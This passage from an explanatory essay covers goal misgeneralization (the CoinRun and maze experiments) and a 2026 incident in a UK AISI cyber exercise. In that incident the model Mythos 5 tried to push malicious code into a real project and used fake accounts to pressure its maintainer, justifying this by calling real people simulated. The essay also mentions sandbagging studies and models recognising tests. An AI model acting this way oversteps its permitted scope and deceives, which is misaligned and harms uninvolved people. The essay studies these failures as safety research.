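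Nobody can reliably predict which goal a model will learn when more than one fits its training. Langosco and colleagues expect models to prefer goals that use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. They trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials that counted. Even a perfect description of the training mazes would not have shown whether the agent would follow colour or shape.

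The two parts of a single agent can learn different things. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The actor and critic had trained together on the same levels, and neither had learned the intended goal.

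To cover goal misgeneralization, a record would need entries about the learning algorithm as well as the data. Few people would currently know what to put in those entries.

Auditing games test how well investigators can find what a model has learned. One team trains a model to hide something, and another tries to discover it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the idea to models that deliberately perform below their ability. However, success in such a game would be weak evidence that investigators could succeed in cases like CoinRun. The first team has to train the hidden behaviour into the model, usually with examples that favour it over the obvious one. An investigator with the training data might find those examples, but the original CoinRun levels contained no examples of this kind.

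### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in AISI's security tests at the time, and that the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

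In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model's written reasoning described the people it was targeting as simulated parts of the exercise.

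Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether a mistaken belief could explain this. On long tasks, models work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses so that nothing reached the real internet.

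After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it went on with the task instead, it kept attacking in all 25 runs that had all 16 additions. Adding a further section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

So the model could recognise that the maintainer was real, and a lack of that ability doesn't explain the attacks. In that respect the incident resembles goal misgeneralization, but whether it was depends on what the training rewarded. If some training tasks rewarded finishing by forbidden means, this was a specification failure. If every reward was correct, finishing the task may have coincided in training with finishing it harmlessly.

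Järviniemi and colleagues could not settle this. They suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. As evidence, they catalogued 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every such argument they observed pointed towards a simulation. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. But they describe their evidence about training as relatively indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model, and they had not traced the behaviour to anything in training.

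The testers' own assumption is easier to identify. In August, Cyber Daily quoted AISI's explanation that the exercise had a faulty set-up with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had not told the models to avoid manipulating people. With models that had received alignment training, the institute explained, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". As an entry, this might read:

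> A model with alignment training will not deceive or attack people outside the exercise, even if the exercise has no solution and nobody has told it not to.

Written out like this, the assumption looks doubtful enough to test on a copy of the exercise with no internet access. But it concerns the conditions of use, and a tester who had recorded it would still not have learned why the model behaved as it did.

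### What Anthropic found in its training

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. In one of them, Mythos 5 had again described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic, which had the training data, searched the model's training for the source of this biased reasoning. It found some possible causes but no definitive root cause.

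Many training environments are simulations, so models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model correctly judged that the setting was simulated and used this to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. The episodes became rarer as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't steadily strengthening the habit.

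This looks much like CoinRun. No real person can get hurt in a simulation, so a model that finishes its tasks carefully and one that finishes them without regard for harm may earn the same reward. Everyone at Anthropic presumably knew that many of the environments were simulations, just as CoinRun's designers knew where the coin was. The parallel may not hold, since faulty tasks may also have rewarded bad behaviour directly.

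The other possible cause is Anthropic's decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without some early tasks. Anthropic had built these tasks with a legitimate obstacle that made them impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version with the tasks and another without them. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and little evidence that they helped. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable.

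Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of such tasks. The average score on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that the tasks reduce the problem, but weaker evidence that leaving them out caused it, because the experiment used more varied tasks than the ones Anthropic had dropped. The released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions, so the two original versions differed in more than one way.

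An assumption record could have helped here. Whoever chose the second version was assuming something like "leaving out these tasks will not make the model noticeably more reckless". The record would have cited the alignment tests as grounds, and a reader could have asked whether those tests included any impossible tasks. Anthropic says its tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. After the incidents, investigators would have found the dropped tasks listed in the same entry.

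### Correlations to break before release

For goal misgeneralization, the most practical use of a record is to list things that always occurred together in training, with a test to separate each set. The rows of the table come from experiments, except the last, which is a suspicion about Mythos 5.

| What went together in training | Rival goal | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The coin and the right-hand end | Run right | Move the coin |
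| Playing the game and having monsters around | Always collect shields | Continue after the monsters have gone |
| The correct order and the partner's order | Follow the partner | Supply a partner that goes the wrong way |
| A line's shape and its colour | Go to anything yellow | Offer a red line and a yellow gem |
| Finishing a task and harming nobody | Finish the task at any cost | Set a task with no permitted solution |

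A team can benefit from such a list without thinking of every rival goal. If it notices that the coin's position never varied, it can move the coin, which separates it from the right-hand end, the wall, and anything else at the end of the level that nobody had noticed. Moving the coin wouldn't separate it from its own colour or shape, so each property that stayed constant needs its own test.

These tests are harder to run on language models because, unlike CoinRun's agents, which had no way of knowing that somebody had moved the coin to test them, language models may recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and three newer Anthropic models in 1% or less. But the newer models were much more likely to suspect that they were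 in an alignment test, a possibility that Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated, correctly, that its tools' results were fabricated.

### A shorter list of suspects afterwards

After a failure, investigators first have to check whether the model kept its skills, because an agent that gets stuck or breaks down needs a different explanation. Langosco and colleagues do this formally by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal, averaged over the possible goals, with how probable it would be under an unoptimised policy. In a small grid world, a path to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical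 in larger worlds. Shah and colleagues suggest a rougher test, checking whether a little extra training or a better prompt quickly produces the intended behaviour. If it does, the model probably already had the skill.

The record can then narrow the search, because a correlation can explain the failure only if it no longer held when the model failed. Suppose the builders of the parcel robot had recorded that the dock in training was always at the north end, under the brightest lamp, painted yellow and next to the office. In the new warehouse, the dock is at the south end and far from the office, but it is still yellow and brightly lit. If the robot ignores the dock and carries its parcels to the north wall, colour and light can't explain why, which leaves the north end and the office. If the new office is also by the north wall, the investigators can block it from view and see where the robot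 goes.

The record can explain a failure only if its four items include the cause. Suppose that in a third warehouse the robot carries its parcels to a spot on the south wall that is unpainted, dimly lit and far from the office. None of the four items can explain that, so the cause is something nobody listed. The investigators would then have to vary the warehouse one feature at a time, much as they would have with no record.
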